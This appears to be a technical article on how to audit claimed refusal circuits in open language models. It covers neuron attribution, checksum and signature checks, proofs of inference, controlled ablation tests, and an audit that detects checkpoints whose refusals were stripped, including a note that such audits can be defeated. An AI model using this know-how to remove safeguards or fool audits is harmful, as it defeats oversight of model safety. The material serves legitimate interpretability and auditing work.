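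Liu and colleagues' method, perturbation probing, starts from the words in the logit gap. The model scores each word in its vocabulary using a vector for that word. Subtracting the average vector of the compliance openers from that of the refusal openers gives a direction, d. Each neuron n writes a fixed vector wₙ. Its coupling, cₙ = d · wₙ, depends only on the weights and measures how much one unit of activation moves the gap.

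The model then processes each prompt twice, once as written and once with a small change that disrupts its recognition of the harmful subject. For refusal, the researchers swap neighbouring letters in a key word. A person can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens. The change in the neuron's activation, altered minus original, is Δaₙ, and the neuron's signed importance is

Iₙ = cₙ · Δaₙ

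Here is an invented example with three neurons.

| Neuron | Coupling cₙ | Original activation | Altered activation | Δaₙ | Iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1.0 |
| B | −0.2 | −3 | 1 | 4 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 0.1 |

The scores add up to −1.7, so the change to the prompt should lower the logit gap by about 1.7. Neuron A pushes towards refusal, but less so once the key word is garbled. Neuron B has a negative coupling and a negative activation on the original prompt, which together also favour refusal. Neuron C reacts more strongly than either but has almost no coupling to the words in the gap. Neuron A has the largest Iₙ by size, followed by B and then C.

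The coupling formula counts only a neuron's direct effect on the output, so it misses any effect the neuron has through later layers. The formula also needs a correction in models such as Gemma that rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream.

Herring and colleagues rank neurons by activation alone. They run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, take each neuron's average activation on the last token, and subtract:

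δₙ = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

They keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, after discarding any that fire strongly on nearly everything. One of their harmful prompts asks how to make a fake ID, and its harmless partner asks how to make a paper airplane. Pairs like this differ in subject as well as in harm. Some of their tests use only eight prompts of each kind, so a neuron that tracks the subject could be selected by mistake.

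Their score also leaves out what a neuron writes. In the invented example, ranking by the size of the activation change would reverse the order and put C first. The method can still be useful, because a neuron like C might influence refusal through later layers, which the coupling would miss. Since the two methods measure different things, a publisher has to say which one produced the list it releases.

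In a third approach, Yu and colleagues attach an on-off switch to every unit and train the switches, with a penalty for each unit left on, until a small set of units reproduces the model's behaviour. The size of the circuit depends partly on the size of the penalty.

A neuron can rank highly without affecting the behaviour, because a ranking only compares neurons with each other. Liu and colleagues applied their method to eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B and found that ablating the top-ranked neurons had no effect on six of them. A late position in the network also proves little. When Herring and colleagues ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 87% of the top 200 for refusal were in the last three layers, but so were 86.5% of the top 200 for naming capital cities.

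### A specification for Qwen3-4B

Qwen3-4B has 350,208 neurons, with 9,728 in each of its 36 layers. Liu and colleagues ranked them all using 16 harmful prompts about subjects such as weapons, drugs and fraud, and kept 50, or 0.014%. They report that these neurons are in layers 29 to 35, the last fifth of the network. They call the 22 neurons with positive couplings, like neuron A in the example, "gatekeepers", and the 28 with negative couplings, like neuron B, "amplifiers".

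The effect of ablating more neurons levelled off at about 37, and the researchers rounded up to fifty. Which neurons make the list depends on the subject of the prompts. When the researchers repeated the search with prompts about suicide, about two-thirds of the fifty turned up again, but the neuron ranked first in the general list fell outside the top 500.

This is how their paper fills the ten fields.

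| Field | What the paper supplies | What an auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The name Qwen3-4B | The exact revision and a hash |
| Precision | A statement that the method works at any precision | The precision of these runs |
| Template and system prompt | Nothing | Both, and whether reasoning was on |
| Components | The top 20 in print, with 500 said to be in a supplementary file | Confirmation of which fifty, and of their layers |
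| Intervention | Setting the neurons' output weights to zero | Nothing more |
| Prompts | Subjects of the 16 discovery prompts; names of two public test sets | The text of the 16, and which 200 prompts came from the HarmBench set |
| Refusal scorer | The logit gap with sample words; labels for full replies | The complete word lists and one definition of the gap |
| Predicted effect | An average fall in the gap of 56.6% on HarmBench, with a 95% interval of 52.8 to 60.4% | The smallest effect that would count as a pass |
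| Controls | Fifty random neurons from the same layers and fifty from early layers | The neurons chosen, or the rule and random seed |
| Scope | The refusal template, judged mainly by the first token | Whether the claim covers other languages and long conversations |

Some of the details the paper does give are inconsistent. Its table of the top 20 neurons includes two in layer 28, which is outside the stated range. Different layer numbering wouldn't explain this, since the stated range and the table both end at layer 35. The text lists 13 amplifiers among the 20, but the table marks 14.

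The scoring rule is a bigger problem. To combine a neuron's results over the 16 prompts, the published algorithm squares the values, averages them and takes the square root (the root mean square). The result can't be negative, yet every score in the table is negative. The researchers may have used an ordinary average or restored the sign afterwards, and the choice can change the ranking. For example, values of 1 and −1 have an average of 0 but a root mean square of 1.

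The logit gap also has two definitions. The main equation uses the average score of the words in each set, but one table of results uses the highest score in each set. Suppose the refusal words score 10 and 4 and the compliance words score 8 and 7. The averages are 7 and 7.5, so the gap is −0.5, which predicts compliance. With the highest scores, the gap is 2, which predicts refusal.

An auditor could still run the test by choosing reasonable values for the missing settings. If the result matched the paper's, the finding would have held under somewhat different conditions. A mismatch would be much harder to interpret, because any of those choices might have caused it.

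### The Nous Research list

Nous Research has published a longer list for a different model, as an interactive chart of 200 refusal neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The chart uses the method of Herring and colleagues, ranking neurons by the difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Two versions of the chart each cover 200 neurons but give different layer counts and percentages. Nous Research's *Refusal Circuit* page gives 21 layers and 0.087% of the model's feed-forward neurons, while the *Model Neuroscience* article gives 15 layers and 0.044%. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 feed-forward neurons, or 458,752 in all, so 200 neurons is 0.044%. The 0.087% figure results from counting only 16 layers, the number that Herring and colleagues' paper wrongly gives for this model. There are 21 layers from layer 11 to layer 31, but the chart's neurons apparently occupy only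 15 of them. A specification that stated its totals would have exposed both errors.

The list also leaves out part of the circuit in the paper. Keeping 0.1% of the neurons would give about 459, but the chart shows only 200, which the article describes as a sample. The paper's ablation results are for the larger set. An auditor could ablate the 200 and measure the effect, but Nous Research has published no predicted effect to compare it with.

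## Confirming that the model is the one described

Before ablating anything, the auditor has to confirm that the downloaded files contain the checkpoint the publisher tested. Otherwise a failed test could mean that the circuit is wrong or that the auditor tested a different model.

### Matching the files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching hash. A specification that includes the hash of every model file therefore identifies one exact set of weights.

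Fisa (2026), in *Caleta*, describes a program that refuses to start a model until its file a passes two tests:

|a| = b and SHA256(a) = h

Here |a| is the file's size in bytes, and b and h are the declared size and hash. One of Fisa's test files, a compressed Qwen model with half a billion parameters, has 491,400,032 bytes. *Modelstamp* (2026) describes a similar tool that compares the sizes first, so it catches an incomplete download before any hashing.

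A match shows only that the file agrees with the declared hash. Anyone who can replace the weights on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside them. Digital signatures make this harder. *Sentry* (2025) describes a signing system called Sigstore, in which the publisher hashes the file and signs the hash, and the user recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification extends this to a whole folder of model files, and NVIDIA uses it for the models in its catalogue. But the systems that download and run models don't yet check signatures automatically, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), so an auditor should expect to check them by hand. The publisher should also sign the circuit specification, so that nobody can pair a genuine model with an altered list of neurons.

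### Same weights, different behaviour

Two copies of a model with identical weights can still give different replies if their chat templates or tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are different. A hash of the weight files alone may not cover these components. If someone had added a system prompt to the template telling the model to be cautious, the auditor would measure refusals caused partly by that prompt.

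Computers also round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the software and on how many prompts they are processing together. In *Sable*, a paper on proving what a model computed, Solberg (2026) points out that if one token changes, every token after it changes too.

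Lower precision has a larger effect. Solberg compared the 16-bit Qwen3-32B with two 8-bit versions on Wikipedia text, and their first choice for the next token matched the original's at 94.8% and 92.4% of positions. Scores on two standard benchmarks moved by half a percentage point or less, but the style of the answers changed much more. On 1,319 school maths problems, the 16-bit model opened 92 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, while one 8-bit version did so 43 times and the other 324 times. Because these were maths answers written without a chat template, they don't show how often a refusal would change. But the logit gap depends on how a reply opens, and rounding alone changed many openings here.

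Many people who run open models at home use compressed files, often made by a third party, in a format called GGUF. A signature on the original weights doesn't cover these files. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could recreate such a file exactly from the information published with it. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF collections on the model-hosting site Hugging Face and found none with enough information, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file.

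The files can often still be reproduced. For four Qwen collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. They then recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. Until publishers record such details, an auditor who wants to test a compressed model should make it from the signed weights, or ask the publisher to specify and hash the compressed file. A third party's signature on the file would show who made it, but not that it came from the original weights.

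The auditor can run the checks in this order:

1. Get the specification, hashes and signature from the publisher, and verify the signature.
2. Compare the size and then the hash of every file, including the tokenizer, template and configuration files.
3. Keep the files where nothing can alter them. Fisa warns that someone could replace a file after the check but before the program loads it.
4. Set the precision, template, system prompt and sampling method as specified, and record the software version and hardware.
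5. Run the model without any ablation on some of the publisher's prompts, and compare its refusal rate or logit gap with the published figure.

If the hashes match but the last check fails, the fault is probably in the set-up rather than the circuit. This check would have exposed the conflicting refusal rates that Herring and colleagues reported for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

### When the hash does not match

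A hash can't measure how much a model has changed. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and so does retraining the model until it never refuses. An auditor who receives a modified copy therefore needs another way to find out how the modification affected its refusals.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (July 2026) offers a partial answer. Its audit compares the copy with a trusted reference, such as the publisher's original, to check whether somebody has removed the refusal mechanism. It combines two measurements, both taken in roughly the middle third of the model's layers.

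The activation gap measures how differently the model represents harmful and harmless requests. The study used 500 pairs of prompts, with both prompts in a pair on a similar topic and starting with the same verb. At each layer, it measures how far apart the average residual streams for the two kinds of prompt are along the reference model's refusal direction. Averaging over the layers gives one number per model, and the audit divides one by the other:

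ρ = gap in the copy ÷ gap in the reference

If the reference has a gap of 8 and the copy has a gap of 2, ρ is 0.25. A value near 1 suggests the mechanism is intact, and a value near 0 suggests it is gone.

The weight-difference energy needs no prompts. The audit subtracts the copy's weights from the reference's, using the matrices through which attention heads and neurons write to the residual stream. Any matrix of differences is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength σ (its singular value). The energy is the strongest pattern's share of the total:

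E = σ₁² ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

E is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82, for strengths of 3, 1 and 1, and 0.25 for four equal strengths. A high value means one simple pattern accounts for most of the change, which is typical of edits that remove a refusal direction.

Each measurement compensates for a weakness in the other. The activation gap is specific to refusal, but it measures a single direction and can miss a removal that involved several. It can also miss changes in reasoning models, which may decide whether to refuse while writing out their reasoning, after the audit takes its reading. The energy detects many of these edits but can't distinguish removing refusals from adding them. When the study took a model that had lost its refusals and trained it to refuse again, the model refused every harmful test prompt, but E was still 1.0.

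The audit combines the two by converting each to a number of standard deviations above or below the average for a comparison group, then adding them. It reverses the sign of ρ first, because a low gap is the suspicious result.

### How well the audit works

The study tested the audit on 57 public checkpoints that had lost their refusals and 37 with harmless changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning or a merge of two models. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, so it ranked a random checkpoint without refusals above a random one with harmless changes 95% of the time. The AUROC was 0.84 for the activation gap alone and 0.90 for the energy alone.

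AUROC describes the ranking, but an auditor also needs a cut-off. The study set the cut-off using all model families but one, tested it on the family left out, and repeated this for each family. The audit flagged 90% of the checkpoints without refusals and 11% of the harmless ones. The study reports a balanced accuracy of 0.89, which is the average of the share of checkpoints without refusals that were flagged (90%) and the share of harmless ones that were cleared (89%). Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because the groups differ in size. A detector that flagged everything would classify 61% of these checkpoints correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

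An auditor can't tell from these rates alone how likely a flagged checkpoint is to have lost its refusals, because that also depends on how common such losses are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 modified copies have lost their refusals. The audit would correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 105 of the other 950, so only 30% of the flags would be right. The study sensibly treats a flag as a reason for a person to look more closely.

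The harmless group included no compressed copies, which are among the most common modified files, and no models trained to refuse more, so the false-alarm rate for either is unknown. An automated judge classified which checkpoints had lost their refusals. A second judge, which scored harmful content instead of refusals, disagreed on four of the 59 checkpoints it reviewed.

The audit fails completely if the reference is not genuine. The auditor should choose the reference and check it against the publisher's signed hash, and never accept one suggested by whoever uploaded the copy. An honest mix-up is less serious. In one test, using the pretrained base model instead of the chat model lowered E from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the edit. A determined owner who knows how the audit works can also defeat it. One model built for the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, passed the audit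 but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts.

Even if the modified copy correctly passed the audit, that would not show that the publisher's specification applies to it. In a model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-4B, the audit examines layers 11 to 24, while the neurons that Liu and colleagues list are in the last fifth of the network. The auditor can directly compare those neurons' weights with the original's. Even if the weights are identical, the neurons may receive different inputs because earlier layers have changed. The copy is a new checkpoint, so it needs its own ablation test.

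### A model on someone else's server

Many people use open models through a company's server and see only the text it returns. They can't hash the weights themselves, and the company could be running a cheaper model or a more heavily compressed copy. A proof of inference is evidence, sent with the reply, about which weights produced it. It relies on a commitment, a short code like a hash that someone computes from the weights in advance. The server can later reveal individual weights and show that they belong to the committed set.

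Solberg's system, Sable, proves the entire computation. The rounding differences described above make ordinary inference hard to prove, so Sable first converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers and has a fixed rule for every rounding step. The server runs this version and produces a proof that it followed every rule, using the committed weights, from the prompt to the last token. The proof also covers how the server sampled each token and why it stopped, so the server can't cut a reply short unnoticed. Checking the proof doesn't require the weights.

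The check still works only if the commitment comes from the publisher's release or from the customer's own calculation on the public weights, never from the server. The customer must also tokenize the text and see the full sequence, including any system prompt the server added. This matters especially for refusals, since a hidden instruction could change them without any change to the weights.

Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. In Solberg's tests on this model, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as inference. Sable also doesn't hide the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, which is no problem for an open model. For closed models, Solberg points to Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs, but by default checks only one token per proof.

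The whole-number version is a slightly different model from the one people download. Its top token matched that of the 16-bit Qwen2.5-32B at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% and 93.9% for two ordinary 8-bit versions. Solberg measured general knowledge and maths but not refusals. A circuit specification written for the 16-bit checkpoint might not hold for the version that Sable proves, so an auditor would have to repeat the ablation test there.

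Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. In their protocol, published in March 2026, the server commits to a record of every activation in the run. The customer picks a random value in the model's output and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

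where aⱼ is the chosen activation, the aᵢ are its inputs, the wᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. The customer then picks one of those inputs at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

A model that behaves very differently should have different activations in many places, so a random path should pass through some of them. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version, which is relevant here because base models don't reliably refuse. The weights differed by only about 5%, but the activations differed measurably on the paths they tested. However, they used only 25 short texts, and any real check needs some tolerance for rounding. That tolerance could hide a small change.

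The protocol can miss some kinds of cheating. If a dishonest server falsified a single value in a layer of N neurons, checking one random path would detect it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer with 4,096 values, that is about 0.02%. Checking more paths raises the chance of detection but makes the proof larger, and the paper leaves full protection for language models as an open problem.

| | Solberg's Sable | Protocol of Anchuri and colleagues |
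|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Llama-2-7B |
| Server's extra time | 92.5 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record |
| Proof size | 134.8 MiB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | About 19 seconds on one processor core | 12.44 milliseconds |
| What a pass supports | The whole-number version of the committed model produced exactly this reply | The server probably did not use a model that behaves very differently |
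| Source of the weight commitment | The publisher, or the customer's own calculation from open weights | A public record, which the protocol assumes is correct |

The models and hardware differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM, an older system, on their own machine, where it took 388.3 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama-2-7B.

Both kinds of proof establish which weights ran, but not what any particular neuron does, so they don't test the circuit claim. If a publisher picked fifty neurons at random and called them the refusal circuit, the hashes would still match and every proof of inference would still pass. The auditor has to ablate the neurons to find out what they do.

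## Running the ablation test

The auditor starts by measuring how often the intact model refuses, with the same prompts, settings and scorer that will be used for the ablated model. The auditor shouldn't copy this baseline from the publisher's paper, because a small difference in set-up could look like an effect of the ablation. Running the ablation software with an empty list of neurons is also worthwhile, because if the replies differ from the intact model's, the software is changing something it shouldn't. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *SafeEvo* and got exactly the same text as from the intact model.

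### Checking the scorer

The refusal scorer needs its own test against human labels. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared two scorers on replies to XSTest. The WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of replies, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. Those figures exclude replies on which the three annotators disagreed, and the annotators agreed with one another only 89.7 to 95.3% of the time.

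Scorer errors sometimes have little effect on a study's final result. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) estimated by simulation that mistakes by their refusal judge would change their overall measure of harmful output by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Phrase matching may be more error-prone in an ablation test, because the ablation can change how a model words its refusals. If a model switches from stock apologies to indirect refusals, a phrase matcher will count fewer refusals even though the model still declines every request.

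Partial refusals are even harder to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97.21% of refusals but only 48.57% of partial refusals. An intact model may give mostly clear refusals, while an ablated one may hedge, warn or change the subject. A scorer that did well on the intact model may therefore fail on the ablated model's replies, which matter most for the test. The auditor should also label a sample of replies by hand after the ablation, without knowing which intervention produced each one.

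Written rules help with borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model as the judge and gave it written rules. Under those rules, an empty deflection counts as a refusal, and so does an on-topic answer that leaves out all the actionable detail. A reply that only asks for clarification of a harmless request counts as ambiguous. Other researchers might reasonably classify these replies differently, but the publisher and the auditor need to use the same rules.

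### Ablation, controls and doses

The auditor then ablates all the named neurons at once, using the specified intervention, and runs the prompts again. The auditor repeats this with control sets of other neurons, matched by layer and number. If the specification names twelve neurons in layer 35 and five in layer 31, each control set contains twelve others from layer 35 and five others from layer 31. Neurons in late layers write almost directly to the model's word scores, so comparing them with early neurons would partly measure differences between layers.

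*From Detection to Refusal* ablated ten random sets of heads and neurons, each with as many of both as its circuit, and averaged the results. Using several sets is sensible, since a single one might happen to include important components. But it drew the sets from across the network, so they don't match the number of heads and neurons the circuit has in each layer.

In the earlier example, ablation reduced a model's refusals from 90 in 100 to 45. Suppose the average control reduces them to 80. General damage could then explain ten of the 45 lost refusals, leaving 35 that depend specifically on the named neurons. Even a layer-matched control can understate general damage, because a randomly drawn neuron may barely activate on these prompts. Drawing control neurons with activations similar to those of the named neurons makes the comparison stricter.

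Graded doses show whether the effect grows as the auditor ablates more of the list. The auditor can also vary how far the intervention moves each neuron. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why setting every activation to zero doesn't give every neuron the same dose. They compare a neuron's activation on a prompt, a, with its activation on a matched prompt of the opposite kind, a′. If m is the midpoint between the two, setting the activation to v gives a dose of

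λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

λ is 1 when the neuron keeps its original value, −1 when it takes its value from the matched prompt, and 0 at the midpoint between the two.

If a neuron has an activation of 3 on a harmful prompt and 1 on its harmless partner, setting it to zero gives a λ of −2, well past the harmless value. If the harmless activation were 2.8, the neuron would barely distinguish the two prompts, but the same ablation would give a λ of −29. Ahmad and colleagues worked with true and false statements, which are easy to pair because only one fact has to change. An auditor studying refusal would have to write harmful and harmless prompts that match almost as closely.

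The auditor repeats the whole comparison on held-out prompts, then on harmless ones, where the ablation should have little effect unless the intact model was over-refusing. Finally, the auditor checks the model's general ability by running a standard knowledge test and reading some ordinary replies. When Liu and colleagues ablated 1,000 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, all 12 of the refusals they were tracking disappeared, but roughly half the replies were garbled, so the result provides little evidence about refusal in particular.

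### Patching and restoration

To test sufficiency, the auditor transplants activations from one run to another. Patching gives the named neurons, on a harmless prompt, the activations they had on a harmful one. If F is the logit gap, the share of the difference that the neurons explain is

(F_patched − F_harmless) ÷ (F_harmful − F_harmless)

The auditor should also let the model write a reply, to see whether it actually refuses.

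Restoration begins with a harmful prompt altered so that the model is less likely to recognise it, for example by swapping letters in a key word. The auditor then returns only the named neurons to the values they had on the unaltered prompt and measures how much of the lost gap comes back:

(F_restored − F_altered) ÷ (F_original − F_altered)

If the gap falls from 10 to 4 and restoration brings it to 10.5, the score is 6.5 ÷ 6, or 108%. A score can exceed 100% even if the neurons don't explain everything, because altering the prompt may also have changed other components in ways that favoured refusal, and restoration leaves those changes in place.

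Both tests need controls, because transplanting any large set of activations between prompts might disturb the model. Suitable controls include transplanting the activations of random neurons from the harmful prompt and those of the named neurons from a second harmless prompt.

### The fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Liu and colleagues ran most of these tests on their circuit for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Result |
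|---|---|
| Ablating the fifty neurons, 16 discovery prompts | Logit gap falls by 64% |
| Ablating the fifty neurons, 200 held-out prompts | Logit gap falls by 56.6% |
| Ablating fifty random neurons from the same layers | Gap changes by +0.2% |
| Ablating fifty random neurons from early layers | Gap changes by −0.7% |
| Patching from harmful to harmless prompts | Explains 89.5% of the gap; 6 of 6 harmless prompts refused |
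| Restoring the neurons on altered prompts | Recovers 107.7% of the gap |

This is good evidence that the fifty neurons strongly affect the logit gap. The effect is almost as large on held-out prompts, and the controls have almost no effect. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker because the refusal test used only six harmless prompts and the paper reports no controls for patching or restoration.

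The researchers also predicted the size of the effect before measuring it. Zeroing a neuron removes the product of its coupling and activation, cₙaₙ, so the predicted change is minus the sum of these products. For neurons A, B and C in the earlier invented example, the products are 1.5, 0.6 and 0.02, which predicts a fall of 2.12. For the fifty real neurons, the predicted fall averaged 38.5 and the measured fall averaged 37.9. These figures are from before the model's final rescaling. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect of ablating the top fifty neurons was 11% larger than predicted, and the error grew as the researchers ablated more neurons.

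Ablating the top ten neurons lowered the gap by just 1.8% on the 200 held-out prompts. Ablating the top 20 lowered it by 39.7%, the top 100 by 64.3% and the top 200 by 71.3%. But in the appendix's comparison of methods, which apparently used the discovery prompts, ablating the top ten lowered the gap by 56.2%. The list as a whole carried over to new prompts, but the order of its first few neurons does not seem to have. An auditor who tested only the top ten on held-out prompts to save time would have rejected the circuit.

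The reported effect also depends on how it is calculated. Elsewhere in the paper, ablating the top fifty produces a fall of 61%, or 49.2% if the calculation uses the highest-scoring word in each set instead of the average. Liu and colleagues say they also ran 200 harmless prompts but give no separate results for them, and they report no test of general knowledge after this ablation. An auditor would have to measure both.

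### Twelve flips and three harmful replies

The researchers then looked at what the ablated model wrote. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the format of the response changed 80% of the time, but they classed only three responses as harmful compliance, and all three contained disclaimers. In another test, on the 16 discovery prompts, the intact model refused 14, and the ablated model complied with 12 of those. The AdvBench result suggests that the ablated model still declines almost all harmful requests, but the second test suggests that it has mostly stopped refusing.

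The scoring categories explain much of the difference between the two tests. In the larger test, 296 of the 520 responses changed from a stock refusal to a warning. For a request for a hacking tutorial, for instance, the intact model generated a statement that it was unable to assist, while the ablated model generated a warning that hacking is illegal and a description of the legal consequences. Another 96 responses became "unclear". The smaller test's only categories were refusal and compliance. Counting every warning and unclear reply as compliance would give the larger test 395 compliant replies out of 520, or 76%. The smaller test had 12 out of 14, or 86%, and with so few prompts a single reply changes the rate by seven points.

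The replies in the smaller test also stopped after 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words, which is long enough to show that the stock apology has gone but often too short to show whether harmful help follows. The prompts differed too, since the 14 came from the set used to find the neurons. Together these differences could explain the whole discrepancy, but Liu and colleagues don't publish the 14 pairs of replies or their scoring rule, so an auditor would have to repeat the test and read the output in full.

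The logit gap is harder to interpret after the ablation. In the smaller test, about half of the gap remained on average, which still favours refusal, yet 12 of the 14 replies no longer counted as refusals. The gap doesn't measure replies that begin with a word from neither set, such as "Hacking". The researchers checked the gap against real replies, but that check doesn't establish that the gap works on an ablated model.

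The count of three harmful replies isn't exact either. One of the three, as quoted in the paper, states that writing software to hack voting systems is illegal, which many readers would call a refusal. But some of the 96 unclear replies began a story or an article on the harmful subject. Seven suicide-related replies counted as improvements because the wording changed from "I am unable to" to "I cannot", so those labels depend heavily on phrasing.

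Most of the 296 warnings would probably count as refusals under the written rules of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. The results therefore support Liu and colleagues' narrow claim about the refusal template, but not the broader claim that the fifty neurons determine whether Qwen3-4B helps with harmful requests.

### Eight models, two ways of scoring

Herring and colleagues tested their method, contrastive neuron attribution, on eight chat models. They selected 0.1% of the neurons using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, set those neurons to zero, and counted refusals on 100 harmful prompts with a keyword scorer. They also ran the test with neurons selected using eight prompts of each kind.

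| Model (chat version) | Refusals before and after, 100 + 100 discovery prompts | Refusals before and after, 8 + 8 discovery prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90% → 34% | 43.4% → 20.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% → 47% | 57.6% → 26.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% → 34% | 88.9% → 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86% → 18% | 72.7% → 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97.0% → 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% → 58% | 92.9% → 34.3% |
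| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% → 2% | 82.8% → 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% → 8% | 65.7% → 5.1% |

Refusals fell in every model. With the larger discovery set, the relative fall was 44% for Llama-3.2-3B and 36% for Qwen2.5-3B, less than the "over 50%" claimed in the abstract for all the models. The difference between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B is striking because they come from the same developer and generation. Unexplained differences between the baselines make the columns hard to compare.

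The researchers also had a language model rate the replies using StrongREJECT, a rubric that runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Scores rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models, though the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. With the larger discovery set, refusal rates fell by an average of 54 points for Llama and 67 for Qwen. Judging by the model's ratings, many of the replies that no longer counted as refusals apparently contained little harmful help. A publisher who reported only the keyword results would mislead readers about how dangerous the ablated models were.

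The ablation had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within a point of the baseline on average. The replies also contained little repetition, although checking for repetition wouldn't catch fluent nonsense.

The main weakness is the lack of a random-neuron control. Herring and colleagues compare their method with a residual-stream intervention and with base models, but neither comparison shows the effect of ablating the same number of other neurons in the chat model. They call their larger discovery set custom but don't say whether it excludes the 100 test prompts, so an auditor should repeat the test on prompts that are certainly new.

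### Circuits in pretrained models

Some base models refuse a fair number of harmful requests, perhaps because their training text includes refusals. Yu and colleagues looked for the circuits behind this behaviour in versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. (Miao Yu also led the earlier SafeSeek study, which trained an on-off switch for every unit.) Their circuits consist of 7,677 to 10,376 weight rows per model, under 1% of those eligible. The control was a random set of rows, with the same number from each weight matrix as in the circuit.

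| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, circuit ablated | Refusals, random rows ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 0.6% | 22.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.9% | 0.6% | 42.1% |

In Qwen, ablating the circuit gives a necessity score of 0.99, but ablating random rows gives 0.63, so most of the fall in the refusal rate could come from damage unrelated to the circuit. Ablating the circuit still scores higher than the control in all three models, by 22 points or more, and in Mistral the random ablation slightly raised the refusal rate. But the test used only one random set per model, so we don't know how much the control results would vary. The Mistral model had also been through instruction training already, so its result can't show what pretraining alone produces.

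Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse, switching off every feed-forward row outside the circuit. The models then refused 100% of harmful prompts, compared with 48.0%, 35.2% and 15.6% when intact. They present this as evidence that the circuit can express refusal by itself. However, they don't report how the models answered harmless prompts, and a model so damaged that it could only output apologies would also score 100%.

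Another problem with treating these results as an independent test is that the search favoured circuits that refused on their own and whose removal made the rest of the model comply. Testing on new prompts shows that the effect generalises, but not that the intact model relies on these rows, particularly since repeated searches found quite different circuits.

The two scorers also overlapped. The intact Llama refused 55.4% of the time and gave unsafe replies 48.4% of the time. These rates add up to more than 100%, so at least six of the 159 replies must have been scored as both refusals and unsafe. The refusal scorer processed only the first 150 characters of each reply, so it would have missed any harmful help that came after an apology.

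### When ablation does nothing

A null result can mean that the specification is wrong. A weak effect may mean that a better list of neurons exists. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating fifty neurons chosen by perturbation probing lowered the logit gap by 30.2%, while ablating fifty chosen by a gradient-based method lowered it by 43.4%. Gradients estimate how much a small change in each neuron would move the output. The search may also have looked at the wrong point in the reply. In the same model, ablating neurons linked to the first word produced compliance on none of 16 prompts, but ablating neurons linked to a later word had a large effect.

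Sometimes the refusal mechanism isn't concentrated in feed-forward neurons. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation had no effect on the refusal gap at any dose. The intervention evidently worked on this model, because ablating 200 neurons for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, lowered the sycophancy gap by 58%. Liu and colleagues think that Gemma-2's feed-forward neurons do carry a refusal signal in earlier layers, but attention cancels it before the model produces its first word. An auditor also can't assume that a result for one generation applies to the next, because ablation lowered the refusal gap by 39% in Gemma-3-4B but had no effect in Gemma-4.

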